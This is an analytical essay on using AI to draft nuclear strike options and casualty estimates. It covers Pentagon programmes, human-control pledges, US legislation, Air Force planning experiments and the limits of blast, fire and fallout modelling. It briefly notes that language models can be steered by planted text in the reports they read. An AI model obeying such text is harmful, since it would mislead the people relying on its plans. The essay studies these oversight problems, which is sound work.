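Faster planning can give a president more time to decide. If staff finish an option in two minutes instead of two hours, the president can use the time saved to think or can strike sooner. Which happens depends on the president, the adversary and the procedures for using the tool.

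Supporters and sceptics also agree in part. Peters, a supporter, wants people to keep the authority to choose courses of action and targets, and Higgins, a sceptic, wants officials to have AI tools. They differ mainly over what proof the government should require before adopting one. Peters would accept a model that predicted better than people do. Higgins and many of the workshop's participants would also want to know whether anyone could catch a wrong answer in time.

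### What the Pentagon is building

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, called for better technology to present information to the president. According to a 2019 IDA paper, the Air Force was then developing a visual tool that fits this goal. Such a display may not need AI.

Cotton went further in October 2024, when he said that STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations in which time is short. The following year he told the Senate that the command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep it "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans" (quoted by Peters). These statements describe the command's intentions but include no product, schedule or test result. They also do not specify whether the software would propose options or only prepare information for the people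 who do.

More detail is available about AI in warning systems. According to the workshop report, the military already uses older, rule-based AI to combine warning data from several command centres, but it is unclear whether the military is considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Agahi describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is a missile. She also reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to find connections that analysts might miss. These systems would help people assess a situation but would not produce options for responding to it.

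Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. They note some progress on cyber security for NC3, but say the department is concentrating on conventional planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. US forces used AI for intelligence and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. Old equipment is another reason for slow progress on nuclear uses. Participants in the 2025 workshop said that much of the US command system was not modern enough to run AI in its operations, and saw this as a chance to set limits before the new systems are built.

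The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on contracts, government documents and commanders' remarks to argue that the AI used against Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. One of its main examples is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making" and reportedly also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client.

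These facts show that the military is buying software to predict what adversaries will do, but not that nuclear planners use it, so the article's conclusion is an inference. The magazine also reports that a Rhombus product made roughly 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 percent) were accurate. That figure means little without information on how difficult the predictions were.

The article is mostly about efforts to stop enemy missiles before launch, by cyber attack, sabotage or air strike. A tool that warned a president of an imminent enemy launch could affect the decision as much as one that ranked US strikes. It might increase or relieve the pressure to attack first. Rhombus says its software once helped to calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use, though others could have mistaken it for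 that.

The low priority of nuclear projects is therefore only partly reassuring. Analysis from conventional AI tools can still reach nuclear planners, as Shanahan warned. Some workshop participants also saw a risk that people would get used to these tools and begin using them in nuclear work.

### What the pledges say about advice

Lin sets out the wording of the main national pledges, and the workshop report quotes a US law from the defence authorisation act for 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a proposed one. Their key words are:

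| Rule | Key words | Does it cover advice? |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Not expressly |
| Joint paper by France, Britain and the United States, July 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Yes, if critical |
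| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human in the loop during "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | Yes, if critical |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Not expressly |
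| Senate committee draft of the 2027 act | No AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | No |

The word "informing" makes the US pledge and the joint paper broader than the others. An option that software wrote for the president, or a casualty estimate attached to it, seems to inform the decision. It is less clear whether producing either one counts as a "critical" action. Lin notes that nobody has settled whether "the loop" includes the assessment of warning data or recommendations about targets.

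McGuire, one of the people who proposed the US pledge, describes it more narrowly than its published wording does. He calls it "profoundly wrong" to read the policy as keeping AI out of NC3, and says that what must stay with the president is the decision to use the weapons. He recalled suggesting in 2021, when he was at the White House, that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials thought the suggestion odd, and he believes the sentence slipped into the review almost because they had bigger concerns.

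Even on the broader reading, the pledge only requires a person to be involved. Lin imagines a fully automated chain from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the national leader. He argues that this would technically keep a human in the loop, although the leader would know only what the system reported. His argument holds for the US-China statement, which covers only the final decision. The US pledge seems to rule out such a chain, because no person would take part in informing the president. But the government could probably meet the pledge's terms by having an officer approve each recommendation before passing it on, even if the officer had no time to examine it. Lin prefers phrases like "meaningful human control" because officials who use them have to say what the person is supposed to do.

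The rules are also unclear about decisions after the first nuclear strike. McGuire insists that a human must make the initial decision, but he expects leaders to delegate many later ones and thinks AI might make some of them, possibly including further decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US pledge refers to the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, which could cover each new strike or only the beginning and end of the fighting. The difference matters in a regional war, where a president might have to make several such decisions.

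The present US administration has reaffirmed part of the pledge. During the Pentagon's recent dispute with the AI company Anthropic, according to Vaddi in the podcast, a Pentagon spokesperson said that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons, that this position had not changed, and that nobody was considering giving the decision to AI. By Vaddi's account, the spokesperson did not mention actions that inform the decision. The promise about the final order therefore remains US policy, but the status of the broader promise is less certain. A president can change either one without asking Congress.

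In July 2025, Higgins still listed the British, French and Chinese commitments alongside the American one. Russia, the only other nuclear power recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has made no matching promise. Vaddi hesitates to call the US-China statement an agreement and regards it as a success mainly because both governments published the same sentence.

None of the governments can check whether the others are keeping their commitments. Satellites can detect a missile silo under construction, but Lin points out that they cannot detect what a computer is doing. Inspectors would have to examine the code it is running, and a government could easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that countries should not rely on such agreements for their safety, and that the risks they can best control come from their own use of AI.

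### What Congress has done

In the 2025 act Congress made it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One of those safeguards is the requirement for human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Vaddi reads this requirement as extending beyond the president, so that a regional commander given authority over some weapons would also have to stay in the loop. On that reading, the law applies further down the chain of command than the pledges do. However, its wording concerns what happens after the president decides and barely addresses the advice that comes before.

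According to Vaddi, Congress has also encouraged the use of AI to support decisions, in tasks such as combining sensor data and intelligence, and has told the Pentagon to make sure that this does not create new risks for strategic forces.

The defense authorization act for 2026 is now law and has a subtitle on AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains. The Institute for Law & AI considers five of the act's provisions especially important, including a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. None of the five is specifically about nuclear advice, although the assessment framework might help the Pentagon judge a planning tool.

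The draft act for 2027 contains the clearest prohibition so far, but it applies only to the decision to launch or detonate a weapon. In June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons in a separate bill, but the Senate committee did not adopt it, according to the Arms Control Association. Her ban would probably have affected option-building directly, since choosing targets is a large part of designing a strike. The committee's version would let software pick the targets and rank the strikes, as long as a person decided to launch.

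That version was not yet law. Committees in both chambers approved their own drafts in June. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, the remaining steps were a vote in each chamber, a compromise between the two bills, another vote in each chamber and the president's signature. In the autumn the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put strong limits into the act. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee also includes a section on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

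The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous functions in weapon systems and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without clearly defining them. It may not apply to a program that ranks strike options on a screen, which is not obviously a weapon system. The directive may also change soon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He was talking about drones and missile defence, and he expected the policy to change more often from now on.

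The Senate draft would require the Pentagon to record the data and logic behind target selection by autonomous weapons and military AI, keep a central file of failures and near misses, and test whether systems work against an enemy who adapts to them. These rules would help officials judge a nuclear planning tool if the final definitions cover such tools. The Pentagon's operational test office would do the testing, but the administration has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds.

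## How software would build a new option, and what limits it

Software that builds a new option would follow roughly the same steps as a human planning staff. It would need the leader's aim and limits, and current information on the forces available. It would then produce candidate plans, remove those that break a limit, rank the rest and give people a short list. Computers already produce candidate plans very quickly, but stating the problem correctly beforehand and checking the plans afterwards take longer and still depend heavily on people.

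### From the leader's aim to a short list

Suppose a president wants to stop further attacks on an ally within a day, without striking near the enemy's capital, while keeping most US forces in reserve. A computer can test a plan against the deadline and the excluded area, but it can test whether the plan "shows restraint" only after someone chooses a measure of restraint, such as the number of weapons used. That choice affects which plans rank highest, and the president may never hear about it.

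US military doctrine calls this first stage mission analysis. Staff read the orders and intelligence, then work out the tasks, the limits, the facts they can rely on, the assumptions they have to make and what the commander still needs to know. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 language models do this. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for judging the results.

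The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of the requirements. Across the models, the pass rate was 58 percent for points that one document stated outright, but only 33 percent for points the model had to infer. The models were especially weak at identifying what a commander would need to know before deciding (31 percent) and when a decision would be necessary (38 percent). A president would need both from a planning staff. No human staff took this test, so the results do not show that people would do better.

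About six in ten of the failures were omissions, which are hard for a reviewer to spot because there is no wrong sentence to notice. An omission at this stage also affects every later step. If nobody enters the fact that a neutral country has closed its airspace, the software will treat every route through that airspace as available.

Content filters can also stop commercial models from finishing the work. Claude Fable 5.1's filter cut off every brief the model wrote for one of the ten crises and four out of five for another. A military version might have a different filter, but planners would need to check that before a crisis.

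Once the software has a description of the problem and the state of the forces, it can generate plans, discard the unworkable ones and rank the rest. Ranking usually means scoring each plan on several measures and deciding how much each measure counts. Suppose plan A scores 9 out of 10 for speed and 4 for restraint, while plan B scores 5 and 9. If speed counts for 70 percent of the total, plan A wins by 7.5 to 6.2. If the two count equally, plan B wins by 7 to 6.5. A president who sees only the winning plan has in effect accepted somebody's decision about how much each measure counts.

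The short list also has to contain real alternatives. The five highest-scoring plans may be nearly identical, which would repeat the weakness of the 1960s war plan. If the designers define the problem as a set of strikes to carry out, the software cannot propose waiting.

### Searching and drafting

People define the problem exactly by specifying the choices, the limits and a formula for scoring a plan. Optimisation software then looks for the plan with the highest score. It does not have to try every combination, because it can discard a whole group of plans once it has shown that none can beat the best found so far.

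Symbolic planners are related programs that use formal rules about what each action requires and changes. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) explains that checking a plan against these rules lets the planners produce sound and consistent plans. Both kinds of program depend on how the problem is defined, so if the definition leaves out the weather, the plan will not account for it.

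A large language model drafts a plan from text, so it can work with a commander's guidance or an intelligence report as written. It may suggest an approach that nobody thought to include in a formal problem. But nothing guarantees that its plan obeys the limits. *IFPV* (2026), a paper on generating and checking military plans, lists typical faults: conflicting actions, plans that use more resources than are available, and physically impossible movements. Language models can also be overconfident in judging whether a plan will work.

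Goecks (2024), of the US Army Research Laboratory, described an early military example in *COA-GPT*. The software gave a language model extracts from military doctrine and a description of the mission, produced courses of action within seconds, and revised them when the commander commented. The test was a battle in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the software as still experimental, although soldiers used it in a large exercise in California this July.

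Gallitelli (2025), an Italian army major, uses COA-GPT in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* to warn against relying too much on numbers. He cites US defence secretary Robert McNamara's use of the "body count" to measure progress in Vietnam. The warning applies even more strongly to optimisation software, which cannot work without a score.

Developers can combine the two methods. A language model could turn the president's guidance into a formal problem, an optimiser could search for plans that solve it, and the language model could then explain the results in plain English. A human check would be most useful before the search begins, because the formal problem is much shorter than the resulting list of plans, and a mistake in it affects all of them.

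The Pentagon already wants software to do much of this work in conventional war. Its Thunderforge project is meant to summarise information, draft operations plans and run automated war games to compare courses of action (DefenseScoop, 2025).

### Why checking takes longer than planning

If a plan has ten tasks and planners can carry out each one in three ways, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible plans. A computer can list them almost at once, but a reviewer who needs two minutes per plan can check only five in ten minutes and would need 82 days without a break to check them all. Twenty reviewers could check 100 plans in ten minutes, or about one in 590.

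Automatic checks reduce the number of plans, though often by less than one might expect. Suppose one of the three ways to do a task needs a special aircraft, and only four are available, so at most four tasks can be done that way. That limit removes 12,585 plans and leaves 46,464. Even if further limits brought the total removed to 99 percent of the original plans, about 590 would remain, and one person would need nearly 20 hours to check them. In practice, the ranking formula would determine which five plans the reviewer saw.

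Reviewers can save time by checking the parts instead of whole plans. Ten tasks with three methods each give only 30 parts, which one person could check in an hour. But two parts can conflict, for instance if both need the same tanker aircraft. Checking all 405 pairs of parts from different tasks would take another 13.5 hours at the same rate.

Staff could do that work before a crisis, which would make a bespoke option partly pre-planned. This resembles the 1973 working group's idea of building small options from weapon and target combinations in the larger plans. During the crisis, staff would still have to check for problems involving three or more parts and for anything that had changed since the review.

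Software can do some of the remaining checks, depending on their purpose. It can reliably test whether an aircraft has enough fuel or a target is on a forbidden list, provided someone has written the rule and the data are correct.

Simulation can find some problems that fixed rules miss, because it plays the plan forward against an imagined enemy. *IFPV* combines this kind of checking with plans written by language models. It reports a mission success rate 19.4 percent higher, and an average cost 41.7 percent lower, than with a language model that writes a plan in one step. But those results came from a simulator, which can reveal only the weaknesses that its designers built into it. Research reviewed in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) found that few combat models other than physics-based ones have been adequately validated.

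It is much harder to judge automatically whether a plan serves the president's purpose. In *MA-Bench*, four qualified planners graded the same sample of work and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but it had an expert-written list of requirements for each crisis, which nobody would have for a real crisis that had just begun. It is also unclear what an automatic check should count as correct when experienced planners disagree.

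### The Air Force experiments

The best public measurements come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments on conventional air operations. In the second, in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to write software to choose the best available weapon for a given target. Developers first watched military crews do the task unaided, then built and revised their tools with the crews' help. The final sessions compared crews with and without the software, according to Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

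Crews took about 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By those figures, the software was about 120 times faster at producing a set of options, or 400 times faster per option. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, gave a lower figure of 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The two officers may have been measuring different things.

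Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each solution would need ten hours to check those for one problem. The tools ranked their solutions, so crews did not have to read them all, but the crews then depended on the ranking.

Ohlund said the software made errors about as often as people did. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and one correction to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent. Claude was more cautious and said the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of software that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

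A programmer could easily add a rule about cloud after seeing that mistake. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to add such checks. The 70 percent figure also shows that errors can cluster. If one correction could repair about a fifth of a tool's recommendations, a single flaw had spoiled that fifth, and the same flaw could spoil all five options on a short list.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had the harder task of producing full courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel and timing. They took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

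This is the strongest public evidence that software can improve plans as well as speed up planning. However, it compares the best of several tools with a typical human result. Ohlund himself added, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), that the organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress, and that one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

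The winning company had also adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. None of the tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's planning model, producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

Weather had caused trouble in the second experiment, but it was not fully included in the third, where organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 percent figure is therefore little evidence of whether the developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and found them a good starting point.

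In May 2026 the Air Force joined three planning functions in software that suggested what could be done about a target, matched forces to each suggestion and then built courses of action. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task a week earlier and could now complete five or six, Henley reports in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that staff were still analysing the data (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

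The share of workable plans will matter more as the Air Force links more steps. If each step were right 97 percent of the time and errors were independent, three steps would all be right 91 percent of the time, and thirteen steps only 67 percent. People checking the work between steps would catch some errors but would slow the process.

The most recent DASH experiment put a Space Force member in charge of a joint crew. Its research lead said the workload data supported the idea that good software can free people's attention in both air and space operations (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

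### What carries over to nuclear planning

The gains in speed should carry over to the parts of nuclear planning that resemble conventional planning, such as finding tankers for bombers or tracking which forces are ready. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans 'faster and sooner' with AI* (2026) quotes General Randall Reed, head of US Transportation Command, as saying AI already lets his staff give STRATCOM options "faster and sooner." His command also used AI agents to reroute supplies during the war with Iran, and officials told Stars and Stripes (2026) that work that might have taken days now took minutes. Admiral Richard Correll, the STRATCOM commander, promised to be "very deliberate" about technology for nuclear forces.

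Searching through thousands of combinations is less useful for a small nuclear strike, because an option with two or three weapons has few possible arrangements and the hard question is whether to use it at all. The search would help more with an option that combined nuclear weapons with conventional forces from several commands, which is where Chambers and colleagues found human planning weakest.

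The Air Force's results are much weaker evidence on whether a tool would be reliable enough. In an air battle, a bad plan may lead to a lost aircraft or a missed target, and the crew may be able to try again. A president might get only one attempt at a limited nuclear strike. At a 97 percent success rate, if errors were independent, a list of five would contain at least one unworkable plan about one time in seven.

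Proving that a tool does better than this would take a lot of tests. A tool that passed 100 realistic tests without an error could still have a failure rate of about 3 percent. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. There are no real cases to draw on, so experts would have to write fictional crises, and *MA-Bench* contains only ten. Software could generate thousands more, but they might all share the same mistaken assumptions.

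Testing matters so much because experts cannot reliably predict how a model will behave by looking inside it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that inspectors under nuclear treaties could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but no similar measurement can reveal a harmful AI decision before it happens.

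Secrecy makes testing harder. The Air Force used unclassified approximations of its real data because approving new software for classified networks might have taken months. Nuclear plans are at least as secret, so fewer developers could work on a tool that uses them, and fewer outsiders could find its mistakes. If developers trained or tuned the tool on substitute data, it might also perform worse on the real plans. Probasco and colleagues warn that AI systems tend to fail when conditions differ from their training.

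A new option would also need the legal review that the stored options have already had. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 136 battle scenarios taken from conflicts since 1945, including dilemmas about human shields and protected sites. Small models designed for limited hardware broke the law in nearly 70 percent of cases, while the leading commercial models mostly complied. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering reduced violations.

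These results suggest that a strong model could help a lawyer find problems in a draft. But most of the scenarios came from civil wars and insurgencies, and none required weighing the effects of a nuclear explosion. A lawyer would also need a casualty estimate, which could contain errors that a legal check would not reveal.

### When the inputs are wrong

If each task in the earlier ten-task plan depends on a different intelligence report, and each report has a 95 percent chance of being correct, there is only about a 60 percent chance that all ten are correct, assuming the errors are independent. The plan may still pass every automatic check, because the checks use the same reports.

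Errors can also spread from one system to another. Saltini and colleagues describe a cycle in which warning data feed the situation assessment, and both update the target database. Many of these systems also serve conventional forces, so a conventional war could damage the inputs to nuclear planning before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

Inputs can fail in several ways:

- **Damaged sensors.** If a radar stops reporting, the software may treat the silence as a sign that nothing is there.
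- **Stale intelligence.** A report may have been accurate six hours ago, but the enemy unit has since moved. Reports on US forces go out of date too, so a plan might rely on bombers that the enemy has just destroyed.
- **Lost links.** Two headquarters may be working from different versions of the situation without knowing it, or staff may be unable to reach the computers that run the software.
- **Planted data.** An enemy may send false signals or alter a database. Language models are also vulnerable to text written to steer them, because they receive reports and instructions in the same form.

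Poorly organised data can cause similar trouble even without an enemy. A captain in the second DASH experiment told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, which suggested to him that the Air Force should organise its data better. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making the data that decision-support systems need available in digital form.

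Losing a link could also force staff to use weaker software. Li and colleagues found that performance fell severely when they compressed models to run on smaller computers. If a mobile command post carried only a compressed model, that model might perform much worse than the version planners had tested. Planners could prevent this by arranging for better hardware in advance.

Li and colleagues also ran tests with contradictory reports inserted into their scenarios, and others with 20 to 80 percent of the information removed. Performance got much worse as more information was removed, but the output may give little sign of this. One mistake the *MA-Bench* experts listed was treating a moderately confident judgment about who carried out an attack as an established fact, which someone reading the plan later would have no reason to question.

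Designers could reduce this danger by showing the age and source of the reports behind each option. The software could also rerun the search with each doubtful report removed in turn, which might be a better use of the computer's speed than producing more plans. If removing one report changed the best option, staff would know to check that report first.

Supporters of AI can fairly reply that human staffs would receive the same bad reports. In the third DASH experiment, crews who had read about 20 pages of briefing material often forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, while the best tools retained everything. Software might also notice a contradiction between two reports that a tired officer would miss. People cannot remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do next either, and Probasco and colleagues regard it as partly irreducible.

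The reply is a good argument against requiring perfect data for software but not for human planners. A fair test would give the planners and the software the same incomplete and partly false reports, then compare their plans. Both sides in the DASH experiment received the same briefing, but people had checked some of its data in advance.

People have some advantages over software when the data are bad. An officer can telephone a base to ask why it has stopped reporting. Two officers may also make different mistakes, whereas two headquarters running the same software on the same data will probably make the same one, so their agreement is not good evidence that the output is correct. These advantages do not tell us how often people would question the software's output.

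The pre-planned options also rely on old information, but their planners knew they would, and many of the targets cannot move. A new option is most valuable when the situation has changed, which is also when it depends most on fresh reports. If the fighting has cut the links that carry those reports, the president may have to choose a pre-planned option from the black book.

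## How well casualties and damage could be estimated in a crisis

A president considering either a stored option or a new one needs an estimate of how many people it would kill. For decades, military staff have been able to produce a rough figure quickly. It is harder to know how wrong that figure might be, because some of the least predictable effects, such as fire, can cause a large share of the deaths.

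### What goes into an estimate

Planners start with the weapon's yield (the energy of the explosion, usually given in kilotons of TNT), the height at which it explodes and the point where it is aimed. They also need to know how many people are nearby, what shelter they have and what the weather is like, all of which can change within hours. If an office district holds 100,000 people at noon and 10,000 at midnight, the same weapon could kill up to ten times as many at noon.

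Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015), in *The Uncertain Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, note that an attacker usually knows more in advance about the circumstances of a strike than the other side does. US planners would know the yield and the intended height of burst, and could choose the hour. They might not know where people were, especially if a conventional war had already driven many from their homes. Differences in such circumstances can easily affect an estimate more than gaps in knowledge of the physics.

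A full estimate would cover several kinds of harm:

- **Prompt effects:** deaths and injuries from the blast, the flash of heat and the initial radiation.
- **Fire:** fires that the heat and blast start, which can merge and burn for hours.
- **Fallout:** radioactive debris that comes down over hours or days, often far downwind.
- **Longer-term harm:** cancers, contaminated land, the loss of power, food and medical care, and possibly a colder climate after a large war.

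The distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. A weapon with eight times the yield therefore reaches about twice as far and covers about four times the area.

Deaths do not rise in strict proportion to the area destroyed, because people are not spread evenly across the land. Suppose a weapon destroys buildings within two kilometres of a military base, and the nearest town is three kilometres away. A weapon eight times as powerful would destroy buildings within four kilometres, including those in the town, so deaths could rise from almost none to thousands. Over a large city, the extra area might be mostly thinly populated suburbs, and deaths would rise less than the area does.

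The main cause of death also changes with yield. According to the physicist Peter Zimmerman, weapons of one or two kilotons kill mostly by radiation and those in the tens of kilotons by blast, while the largest mainly start fires. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains that an explosion near the ground mixes soil and rubble into the radioactive cloud and causes far more local fallout than a higher one. Hardened targets such as missile silos generally require low explosions, so a strike on a remote silo could kill people far downwind.

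### Slow calculations and uncertain ones

Faster software can speed up a calculation that is reliable but slow, but it does not correct one that is quick and badly wrong. The ratings below are based mainly on Frankel and colleagues' review of each effect.

| Kind of harm | Can existing tools estimate it quickly? | How reliable is the estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Blast over flat, open ground | Yes | Good |
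| Blast among city buildings | No, it takes a detailed simulation of the city | Fairly good, if someone runs the simulation |
| Fallout | Yes, using live weather data | Fair, depending on the winds and how much debris the explosion lifts |
| Fire | No accepted military planning tool | Poor for a single target, better for broad totals |
| Cooling from smoke | No, it takes climate models | Very poor |
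| Collapse of power, food and medical services | No adequate tool | Very poor |

From the 1950s to the 1970s, people could work out a nuclear bomb's basic effects with a pocket slide rule. Fast computer programs that don't depend on recent AI have since replaced it. One Pentagon program, the Hazard Prediction Assessment Code, maps the radiation dose at each place downwind.

More computing power would improve estimates of blast effects in a city, where large buildings shield some streets and channel the blast down others. It would improve estimates of economic collapse much less. A US commission once had two teams model the effects of an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics after a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Both teams started from the same initial damage, but their results differed by a factor of ten, and nobody found a clear explanation.

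Even the physical damage from one small weapon is hard to predict. Frankel and colleagues considered a terrorist bomb of one to ten kilotons exploding near the ground in a city. They concluded that the error in the damage estimate would probably be as large as the expected damage, and perhaps much larger. US planners would face fewer unknowns because they would have chosen the weapon and the height of the explosion, but they might know less about the buildings in a foreign city.

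They thought estimates were most useful for an all-out war between the United States and Russia, because they doubted that a president would decide differently on hearing that 200 million people might die instead of 100 million. For a limited strike, a twofold error could change the decision. Existing models are therefore least adequate for the small strikes that a president would be most likely to consider in a regional crisis.

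### Why planners left out fire

The damage criteria in the Pentagon's 1974 guidance followed a long-standing practice of counting blast damage and ignoring fire. Eden (2004), in *City on Fire*, argues that this practice let planners demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. Her book on the subject looks for the cause in how the Air Force worked. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, summarises the book alongside declassified documents.

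During the Second World War, Air Force analysts learned to think about bombing in terms of blast. By the early 1950s they had a numerical system that predicted blast damage well, and nuclear tests helped them improve it. Before one test in 1953, staff made a house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast damage. The improving data gave planners another reason to keep basing their estimates on blast.

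In 1960 President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that the planners had neglected both fire and fallout. The next year, the planning staff concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur". In 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small argued that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. The Pentagon paid for further work until the early 1990s, when Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled it. He called fire "gravy", meaning extra damage that nobody needed to measure.

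Colley's view makes some sense for a planner who wants to be sure of destroying a target, because if the blast alone is enough, any fire only makes success more certain. But for a president who wants to limit civilian deaths, ignoring fire is incautious because it makes the estimate of deaths too low.

Experts disagree about how much leaving out firestorms understates the damage. According to Burr, Eden considers it "very conservative" to say that firestorms double the damage. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes her as writing that a firestorm would reach two to five times farther than blast damage, which would mean 4 to 25 times the area.

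Zimmerman objected in a review of the book that the comparison depends heavily on the height of the explosion, since a higher explosion can spread blast damage over a wider area. He also argued that planners had no reliable way to calculate mass fires before the 1980s, and accused Eden of seeing a conspiracy. Eden replied in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that she had argued against the idea of a conspiracy, and that he had misstated the yield and the height in her main example. His point about the lack of a reliable method is a fair explanation for the 1950s and 1960s, but it does not explain why the Pentagon stopped the research once a method existed.

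Specialists disagree even about whether blast or fire damaged more of Hiroshima. Zimmerman says that blast destroyed a far larger area than fire did, while Frankel and colleagues say that the fire damage extended well beyond the damaging blast. Another letter to Physics Today suggests why this is hard to settle. It says that the Americans who surveyed the two Japanese cities complained that fire had made the blast damage difficult to assess, and that blast also starts fires by disrupting anything flammable.

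Frankel and colleagues report that every attempt to build a fire-prediction tool for military planning failed, but they think existing knowledge could support a meaningful statistical estimate of how much fire adds to the destruction. Such an estimate would be more useful to a president, who mostly needs to know the total, than to a planner, who may need to know whether a particular building will burn.

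Eden estimates that a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon would cause a mass fire covering 40 to 65 square miles. The upper figure is more than 60 percent above the lower one, and a casualty estimate would add uncertainty about how many people were in the area and how many escaped. Death tolls can remain uncertain long after an attack. Estimates of the total deaths in the Second World War firestorms in Dresden, Hamburg, Kassel and Darmstadt range from 167,000 to 300,000.

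### Smoke, climate and the wider damage

Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review what researchers know about the environmental effects of nuclear war. The study, published in June 2025, proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It did no modelling of its own and left out fallout, which was outside its remit.

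The study traces the effects of the explosions through fires, smoke and climate to society, and each step adds uncertainty. Researchers do not know how much of a modern city would burn, how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or whether firefighters could do anything useful. They also struggle to predict whether the smoke would rise into the stratosphere, where it could block sunlight for years, or stay lower down, where rain would remove it fairly quickly.

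These uncertainties can multiply. If four steps in such a chain were each uncertain by a factor of two and all the errors were in the same direction, the final figure could be wrong by a factor of 16. If the errors were independent, the comparable range would be about a factor of four.

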